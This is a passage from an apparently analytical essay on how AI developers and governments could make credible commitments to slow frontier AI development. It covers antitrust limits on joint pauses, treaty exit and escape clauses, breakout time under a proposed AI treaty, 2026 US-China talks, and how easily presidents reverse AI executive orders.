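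The payoffs at the start show why a refusal would not prove this. A developer that sincerely prefers a joint slowdown gets 4 if its rival joins in but 0 if it slows alone, so it has good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. But Sacks is right that words alone cannot distinguish such a developer from one that only wants to hold its rivals back. Some steps are practical to take alone, and taking them is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Altman partly agreed with Sacks. Huamani and Chan reported Altman's comment that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

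By that measure, Anthropic has met part of the challenge. It has accepted a delay of at least six weeks in a race where, as Amodei notes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to impose. The Straits Times saw this gap as a sign of pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. The gap also gives a rough idea of how much more Anthropic would do if its rivals had to do the same.

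The charge of regulatory capture is harder to settle. A slowdown that keeps the companies in their current order benefits whichever is ahead, and Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. However, the November outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small newcomers. Limits on a model's abilities would also affect the leader first.

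Mowshowitz quotes two more passages from the November essay that a company seeking protection would probably have left out. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says complying with AI regulation should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Even so, a company with a large safety staff might find the rules easier to satisfy than a rival close behind it would.

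#### How much time does the lead over China allow?

Sacks's other objection is that slowing down helps China. In August he had argued that an AI regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval, and called it "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. Fortune (2026) quoted his view that this would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints.

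Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote in September that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. In the November essay he wrote that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculated would fit within the lead, though it would use up about two-thirds of a six-month one. American companies could slow down by the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for only if their lead grew or China slowed down too.

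To some extent, the United States can both lengthen its lead over China and seek an agreement with the Chinese government. Amodei wants such an agreement as well as tighter export controls, which could lengthen the lead. The AI Futures Project adds that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. If so, the United States could slow down by more than its present lead suggests, but nobody has measured by how much.

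#### Who should set the pace?

Some critics accept that AI development should slow down but don't want the companies to set the pace. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and argues that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but also suggest how to organise safety talks until the US government provides better leadership.

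Bores and colleagues also prefer public rules, but they asked the companies to negotiate immediately because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They said a private framework should not replace legislation. The independent verification they requested would address some of the critics' concerns, but it would not give the public a say in deciding what pace is too fast.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

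American antitrust law may forbid the kind of agreement that would work best. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a joint pause could be condemned automatically because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

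The risk depends on how the companies arrange the slowdown. Felstead compares three versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a model that fails a safety test sets off a pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement | Nobody can rely on the others |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when to pause | Intermediate | One company's failed test still restricts the others, which a court may treat as collusion |
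| The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other | High | Strongest of the three, if it survives in court |

A count of signatures, a shared definition of "slow", inspections and a penalty for cheating would make a pledge credible, but they would therefore also give a plaintiff the best evidence that its signers had made an agreement.

A good motive may not be a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

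Even a modest legal risk could prevent cooperation. If the threat of lawsuits reduced the payoff for slowing together from 4 to 3.5, each developer in the first example would need to be 80 percent sure that its rival would slow down, instead of 67 percent. If the payoff fell to 3, it would need to be certain.

By 21 September, nine days after the four leaders' statements, a lawsuit had accused their companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development and possibly harming paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs will need to show that the companies did more than publicly support the same essay, which is not in itself an agreement.

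Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

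Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. That may well be true of sharing test methods or incident reports, which does not restrict what anyone sells, but it is less clearly true of a joint limit on the pace of development. Felstead opposes a general exemption because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. He suggests the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. Such guidance would not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

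A law that required every frontier developer to slow down would largely remove the problem, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. The companies also wouldn't have to trust each other, provided the penalty for racing exceeded the gain. Congress has passed no such law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that its prospects could improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a bill on AI risks, but it would still have to get past a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

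## How do treaties combine binding duties with ways out?

An American law could slow American companies, but it would not bind China. Binding China would take an agreement between the two governments, and no court could force either of them to keep it. Governments have signed thousands of treaties even though no court could enforce them. Most treaties give members some way to do less than they promised, or to leave. These provisions make a treaty easier to join but also easier to abandon, so negotiators argue hard over them.

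### The main devices

A withdrawal clause lets a state leave a treaty after giving the other members notice. This protects the state from being trapped if the treaty comes to threaten its security. Arms control treaties usually allow exit if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised a state's "supreme interests", and the state judges this for itself. It can therefore leave for almost any reason, or threaten to leave to win concessions.

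A treaty with a fixed duration ends on a set date unless its members renew it. This limits the damage from a bad bargain, and no state has to be blamed for withdrawing. But a state can delay renewal to get better terms, and it has less to lose by cheating as the end approaches. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

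An escape clause lets a government suspend one duty for a while and leaves the rest of the treaty in force. Governments use such clauses in trade agreements to protect an industry from a surge of imports. If the clause is too easy to invoke, a government will invoke it whenever an industry complains.

A reservation is a state's declaration, when it joins a treaty, that it does not accept a particular term. Reservations can bring in a state that would otherwise stay out over one objection, but they can also let a state get credit for joining while refusing the most important duty. Banning reservations doesn't fully prevent this. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its main articles, yet a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

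Amendment keeps a treaty from becoming obsolete. If every member must agree to a change, any one of them can block it or demand something in return, but if a majority can decide, a state may be bound by duties it never accepted. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has different rules for two kinds of change. A two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind every member. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

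Members also need a proportionate way to respond to a breach without ending the treaty, such as suspending an equivalent duty. However, a state can exaggerate another's breach to excuse its own, or decide that cheating is worth a mild penalty. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating a missile defence treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. It stayed in the treaty while demanding that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

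### What should it cost to use an escape clause?

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that agree to lower trade barriers without knowing how strongly their own industries will later press for protection. The governments first bargain over the penalty for using an escape clause, then set their trade policies year after year. A government under unusual pressure can break the rules for one period, pay the penalty and return to the agreement with its reputation intact. Its partner accepts this because it may need the same clause later.

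Suppose that a state would gain anything from 0 to 10 by breaking a limit for a year, with every value equally likely, and that its partner would lose 6. If the state left the agreement altogether, it would lose future benefits worth 8.

| Price of using the clause | Chance the state uses it in a given year | Chance it leaves in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | – | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
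| 6 | 40% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 20% |

If the state must pay 1 to use the clause, it breaks the limit almost every year, and on average its partner loses more than the state gains. At a price of 9, leaving is cheaper than using the clause, so the state never uses it. A price of 6 equals the partner's loss, so the state breaks the limit only when it gains more than its partner loses. If the partner receives the payment, it is no worse off. Lohmann's model, in which a central banker can be overruled for a penalty, relies on a similar price.

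The penalty also has to apply to every way out. Under the world trade rules that Rosendorff and Milner describe, a country that uses the main escape clause must compensate the exporters it harms or face equivalent retaliation. But it can raise tariffs without compensating anyone if it accuses the exporters of selling at unfairly low prices, so governments have a reason to do that instead.

Escape clauses can also make an agreement easier to reach. States bargain harder over a deal they expect to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer. A temporary way out lowers the stakes, and Rosendorff and Milner argue that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without an escape clause.

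Trade agreements usually have an escape clause, which lets a state suspend a duty temporarily if it accepts a penalty, but the SALT agreements on nuclear weapons had none. One likely reason is that a government that raises a tariff can lower it again the next year. A state that used an escape clause to train a dangerous AI model could accept the penalty and return to the agreement, but it would still have the model. An escape clause in an AI treaty would therefore be safe only for duties that a state can resume without keeping an advantage, such as a limit on how many chips it runs for ordinary services.

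### When should a treaty have an end date?

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models states that agree cooperation will help them all but do not know who will gain most. They can sign for a limited time, learn how the gains are divided, and then renegotiate. An end date is more useful when they are more uncertain. Renegotiation is less useful when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement (Koremenos calls this noise), because the states then learn little about the agreement.

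Her case study was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently before they knew how the treaty would affect their security and their nuclear industries. The negotiators settled on a 25-year term, followed by a conference to decide on an extension. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

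For a later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that states facing more uncertainty about the future were more likely to include flexible terms such as a limited duration. This fits the theory, though a sample of signed agreements cannot show how many negotiations failed for lack of flexibility.

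The effects of an AI treaty would be very uncertain and hard to separate from those of other events. If China caught up with the United States during a slowdown, the cause might be the treaty, a new algorithm or successful spying. An end date would reassure a government that fears a bad bargain, but after five years the government might still not know whether it had made one. The members could instead fix a period in which nobody may exceed the limits, and have a new organisation use that time to work out the conditions for lifting them.

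### Do states keep treaties because they ask for little?

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, when states concluded more than 5,000 multilateral treaties. That was more withdrawals than many scholars had assumed, but a treaty can have dozens of members, so the great majority of memberships did not end this way. Some states left an old treaty to join a newer version. Helfer also argued that threatening to leave can give a state more influence over the treaty's future, so an exit clause affects even members who never use it.

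Low rates of exit and high rates of compliance do not prove that treaties change behaviour. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply because a treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it changes what states would otherwise do. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement.

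Suppose the gain from cheating is the square of the cut a treaty requires, and the strongest punishment other members would carry out is 25. If the treaty requires a cut of 2, cheating gains a member 4, which is less than 25, so everyone complies. Planners who took this as proof that punishment was unnecessary might propose a cut of 8, which would raise the gain from cheating to 64. The treaty would then fail even if members used their strongest punishment.

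*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* presents a model in which states that might later leave a treaty do best to agree on less cooperation than they would if exit were impossible. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a modest treaty that members are likely to keep and an ambitious one that they are more likely to leave.

### Three exits from arms control

#### North Korea and the NPT

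The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give three months' notice of withdrawal and to explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea joined in 1985 and gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. Many governments rejected this reasoning. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

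The notice period worked as intended in 1993, when it gave diplomats a deadline and some time to negotiate. In 2003 they had only one day, and North Korea's expulsion of inspectors the month before was a better warning. The treaty survived North Korea's exit and still has about 190 members. There is little sign that the exit clause persuaded North Korea to join, but the limited term and the right to leave together made the treaty more acceptable to countries such as West Germany.

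#### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences and allowed either country to withdraw on six months' notice. Here the exit clause probably did make joining easier. The American delegation declared that year that the United States might withdraw if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years.

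President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The United States and Russia used the notice period to negotiate a new treaty that reduced their deployed warheads. Because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had only two members, its withdrawal clause let the United States end it quickly and lawfully by leaving. The withdrawal also damaged START II, another arms control treaty, which had never entered into force. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II the day after the withdrawal took effect.

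#### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 of them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty in August. Sixteen days later it tested a missile of a type the treaty had prohibited.

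Russia learned little from the notice, because the dispute was by then several years old. The exit clause did not cause the treaty's collapse, since the United States could have cited Russia's breach as grounds for suspending the treaty without one. The speed of the American test shows that a state can use a notice period to prepare for what it plans to do afterwards. Such clauses were routine by 1987, so it is hard to tell whether this one helped to secure signatures.

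### Ways out of a proposed AI treaty

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those above 10²². Members would also restrict research that makes training more efficient and place all large groups of AI chips under inspection. The limits could last for decades.

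AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different agreement, Plan A, in a scenario where American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes Plan A as an arms control deal that slows the race but continues research on aligning and controlling AI. Replying to the forum critique *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the scenario's authors said the group had debated how much structure to include. Beyond making research transparent, the plan leaves governments to handle most things case by case. The author was willing to adopt a better design if someone suggested one.

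#### Exit

Under the MIRI draft, a state can leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Unlike a state leaving either of those treaties, one leaving the MIRI agreement would first have to give up its large AI chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack its facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they could find in earlier treaties.

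A state could therefore leave the treaty but would still be subject to the ban. This makes sense if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, but it removes most of the reassurance that an exit clause normally gives a hesitant government. A state that wanted to race would not follow the exit procedure, because following it would mean surrendering the chips it needed.

Governments may be more willing to sign under Plan A's case-by-case approach, since they don't have to agree in advance to disarm if they leave. But if a government did want to leave, the others would have to negotiate the terms during a crisis.

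#### Changing the limits

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If the research ban failed and this trend continued, the training limit would have to fall 27-fold in three years to keep abilities constant. After a little over four years, a run too small to require monitoring could produce abilities that now take 10²⁴ calculations.

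The draft gives a technical director the power to change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. This would prevent either from loosening the rules alone, but would let either block a permanent tightening. Other countries could suggest amendments but would be bound by whatever the council agreed, so they would have more reason than the United States or China to want a usable way out.

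Under Plan A, governments could respond to a surprise without waiting for a formal procedure. But every adjustment could become a new negotiation, and a country gaining from the current limits would have a reason to delay it.

#### Responding to a violation

A member accused under the MIRI draft would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A single state could take such action without the council's approval if it had credible evidence and the action was necessary and proportionate. It would have to say publicly what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

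The draft's weak point is that the council must approve surprise inspections and findings of violation unanimously, so the United States and China could each block a case against itself. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and its own threat of force. For these two countries, the most important members, the result would be close to MAIM, with the same doubts about whether anyone would strike a nuclear power. The draft's advantage over MAIM is a numerical red line that both sides would have accepted beforehand.

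Many treaties, including the NPT, do not list punishments. Scher and colleagues specify them because they think punishments deter better when everyone knows what to expect. Plan A leaves more of the response to the governments in power at the time, which avoids committing them to an excessive response but makes small violations more tempting.

Neither group expects its agreement soon. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose to build up to it in stages. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A's authors individually gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also put the chance of the agreement failing or being badly weakened in its first ten years at about 48 percent, or about 6 percent a year if the risk were the same every year. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot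 test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

### Does notice matter if a state can break out in months?

Breakout time is how long a state that stopped complying would need to build what the treaty forbids. For AI, it depends mainly on who holds the chips. The MIRI draft measures chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which can do about 989 trillion calculations a second. The table assumes chips run at half that speed.

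| Chips available | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time for a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (the most allowed without monitoring) | 4 years | 400 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |

Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to be dangerous, and a state would also need time to prepare the data and test the result. Still, a state that kept 100,000 chips until its notice period ended could far exceed the limit within a month. Twelve months' notice would delay the state by 12 months only if it complied throughout, and a state planning to exceed the limit secretly has no reason to give notice.

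The requirement to hand over chips slows a withdrawing country more than the notice itself does. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world had dismantled its existing chips and the industry that makes them. They decided against dismantling both because people could then no longer use today's AI models. In their draft, they accept a shorter breakout time and rely on monitoring to detect a violation early.

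For this to work, the breakout time must be longer than the time other states need to notice and respond. If they need four months and breakout takes one, they will respond three months too late, however long the treaty's notice period is. If the chips are gone and rebuilding takes three years, they have ample time.

A notice period would still be useful when a government is unhappy with the treaty but has not decided to race, because the others could use the time to offer it better terms, as in 1993. But giving notice could also start the race it was meant to prevent. A rival that expected the departing state to keep its chips would want to resume its own work at once, or to attack before the notice ran out.

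### The US-China talks of 2026

The real negotiations between the United States and China are much less ambitious than either proposal. In August, Knapp wrote in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the Trump administration was preparing to host a September summit with President Xi Jinping on AI risk and safety. The leaders met in Washington in late September and also discussed trade, Iran and military communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

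The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

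US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But at the September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

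Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate formal session of the new dialogue, which was due that month.

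The summit's main result on AI was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that competition over AI would not affect this agreement. Three days before the summit, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

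These commitments are shallow by the test that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed. Neither country has to slow its AI development or admit inspectors, and neither had said it wanted machines to start major military operations on their own. Good compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the two could keep a deeper agreement. The incident channel could still be useful, since a government that suspects a rival of sabotage or a dangerous accident would have a way to ask about it.

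The two governments have been more specific about trade. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their tariff truce, extended in September, runs until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, before it expires.

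## How long do a US president's AI commitments last?

Any promise Trump made to Xi about AI depends partly on who succeeds him. American presidents have made most federal AI policy without Congress, and their successors can usually undo it. The clearest case is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked less than fifteen months later. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. It has legal force if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president the power he is using.

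### What the order required

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), mostly assigns tasks to federal agencies, many of them due within 90 to 270 days. Its strongest requirement for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and their safety test results. The tests covered whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

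The reporting duty initially applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second also had to report it. Such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ calculations in about 12 days at full capacity. The Commerce Department could revise these thresholds as the technology changed. The order gave the government information, but it did not require companies to pass the tests or to pause if they failed.

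### One line in a list

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI with one line of *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). According to *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), the list covered 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Their subjects ranged from climate to Covid-19, and the list included no reason specific to AI. Trump did not need a vote, a public notice or a court hearing to revoke the order.

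The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions, but agencies had already carried out many of them. A further order on 23 January, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify actions that might hinder American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI, and senior officials had 180 days to write a plan for AI policy.

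| Policy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Company reports on large training runs | The duty ended. Commerce had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never completed it |
| Checks on foreign customers of cloud computing companies | Commerce had proposed rules but not completed them when Biden left office. The national emergency behind them stayed in force |
| Memoranda on agencies' use of AI | The budget office replaced them in April 2025, but kept chief AI officers and safeguards for high-impact uses |
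| AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up to test models | Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 |
| Advisory board on AI safety and security | The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025 |
| Finished reports and technical guidance | People can still use them, though the government may stop recommending them |

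The rescission of the executive order hurt continuing duties more than finished work. By October 2024, the Biden White House had counted more than 100 completed tasks, and no later president could take back what people had learned from them. *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from the federal standards agency NIST, now contains little more than a note that the order was rescinded. The institute probably survived because the new administration also had a use for people who could test AI models.

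### How long do executive orders usually last?

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) studied executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an order still in force will soon end. In Thrower's theory, how long an order lasts depends on features fixed when the president signs it and on later changes in the political environment.

About three-quarters of executive orders have never been revoked, but many of these deal with routine matters that no successor would bother to undo. Revocation also doesn't always mean that a policy failed. In 1986, a single order by President Reagan revoked more than 360 others, most of which had outlived their purpose. Those revocations make up about 23 percent of the total in Thrower's data, and her main results are weaker without them.

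An executive order on a disputed subject is more likely to be revoked when the presidency changes party. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year. Obama revoked nine of Bush's on taking office, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. Trump's 2025 list of revocations included 67 executive orders. Biden's AI order was an obvious target because the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it.

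A president can revoke an earlier executive order by issuing a new one, as Thrower notes in Notice & Comment, a law blog. So even a government that keeps its own promises may be unable to promise anything for the next one, as with the type shift problem. Suppose each election has a 50 percent chance of producing a president who wants to end a certain policy. If the policy is an executive order, it has a 12.5 percent chance of lasting through three elections. If it is a statute that such a president could get Congress to repeal only one time in ten, the chance is about 86 percent. A company therefore has much more reason to build an expensive reporting system if the policy is a statute.

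*Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a more optimistic model, in which a president's action can last if it strengthens the groups that benefit from it and softens the opposition. Those groups can then defend the policy under a less friendly president. Order 14110 had little time to build such support, and hardly anyone outside the government benefited directly from its reporting duty.

### Would another form have lasted longer?

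A president who wants a policy to last can put it in another form, but each has its own way out.

| Form | How someone can undo it |
|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs another one |
| Agency guidance | The agency issues new guidance |
| Agency rule | The agency must usually publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. Meanwhile, it can stop enforcing the rule |
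| Spending | Congress can decline to renew it, but cannot undo work already paid for |
| Government contract | The agency can usually cancel it, but must pay the contractor's costs |
| Statute | Congress must pass a repeal, which the president can veto. A president who dislikes the law can neglect to enforce it |
| Voluntary pledge at the White House | The company stops doing what it said |

Two investigative boards show the difference a statute can make. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacking incidents, was created under an executive order. It lost all its members in January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. Congress gave legal duties and a separate budget to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. That board has lasted almost sixty years under presidents of both parties.

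Voluntary pledges do not end when the presidency changes hands, because companies make them, not the president. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised Biden that they would have outsiders test their models before release and would protect their model weights. These promises did not lapse when Trump took office, but nobody had the power to enforce them.

The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 has the same weakness. Basu reported that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and that it mentions possible future laws or regulations. The companies promised to try to keep their systems from hacking others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

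### A rule that nobody enforces

The Biden administration's last major AI policy was an agency rule. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule on exports of advanced chips in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule expanded the licences exporters needed and added a control on AI model weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's aims as denying adversaries the inputs for advanced AI and keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

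Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the main requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Department of Commerce told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

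A year later, the Commerce Department had published neither. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. By the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the original announcement, Commerce had explained that it only began the process of rescission. GAO agreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was not a final action, and the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* points out that other chip controls, including some on China, remained in force throughout.

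The rule therefore failed as a commitment even though its text survived. That text still leaves exporters with some legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a later administration might try to penalise shipments that this one allowed. The companies could reply that they relied on the government's own announcement. Neither supporters nor opponents of the controls got a promise they could fully trust.

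### The case for easy reversal

Supporters of revocation argued that Biden's policies were slowing American companies and imposing political views on them. Trump's order of 23 January called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful". Some critics had also objected that Congress passed the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, not to make software companies report their tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the chip rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

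There is also a democratic argument for letting presidents revoke their predecessors' orders, whether or not the policies were good. Biden issued his AI order without a vote in Congress, and voters then chose a candidate whose party had promised to repeal it. If presidents could bind their successors by executive order, whoever acted first would gain a lasting advantage over everyone elected later.

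Early rules may also be wrong. At the rate of improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues cited, a developer in late 2026 could use fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train a model as capable as a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶, the reporting threshold, and would not have to report anything. A permanent threshold would have become outdated, but Commerce could revise the number, so this is a better argument for updating the rule than for abolishing it.

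Reversal can also remove a requirement that the government later needs. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. Order 14110 would have required Anthropic to give the government the results of its tests of how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, but by then no such federal requirement existed. Anthropic might have volunteered the same information, but another developer might not.

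### What Trump ordered in 2026

Mythos helped change the administration's position. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that asks companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

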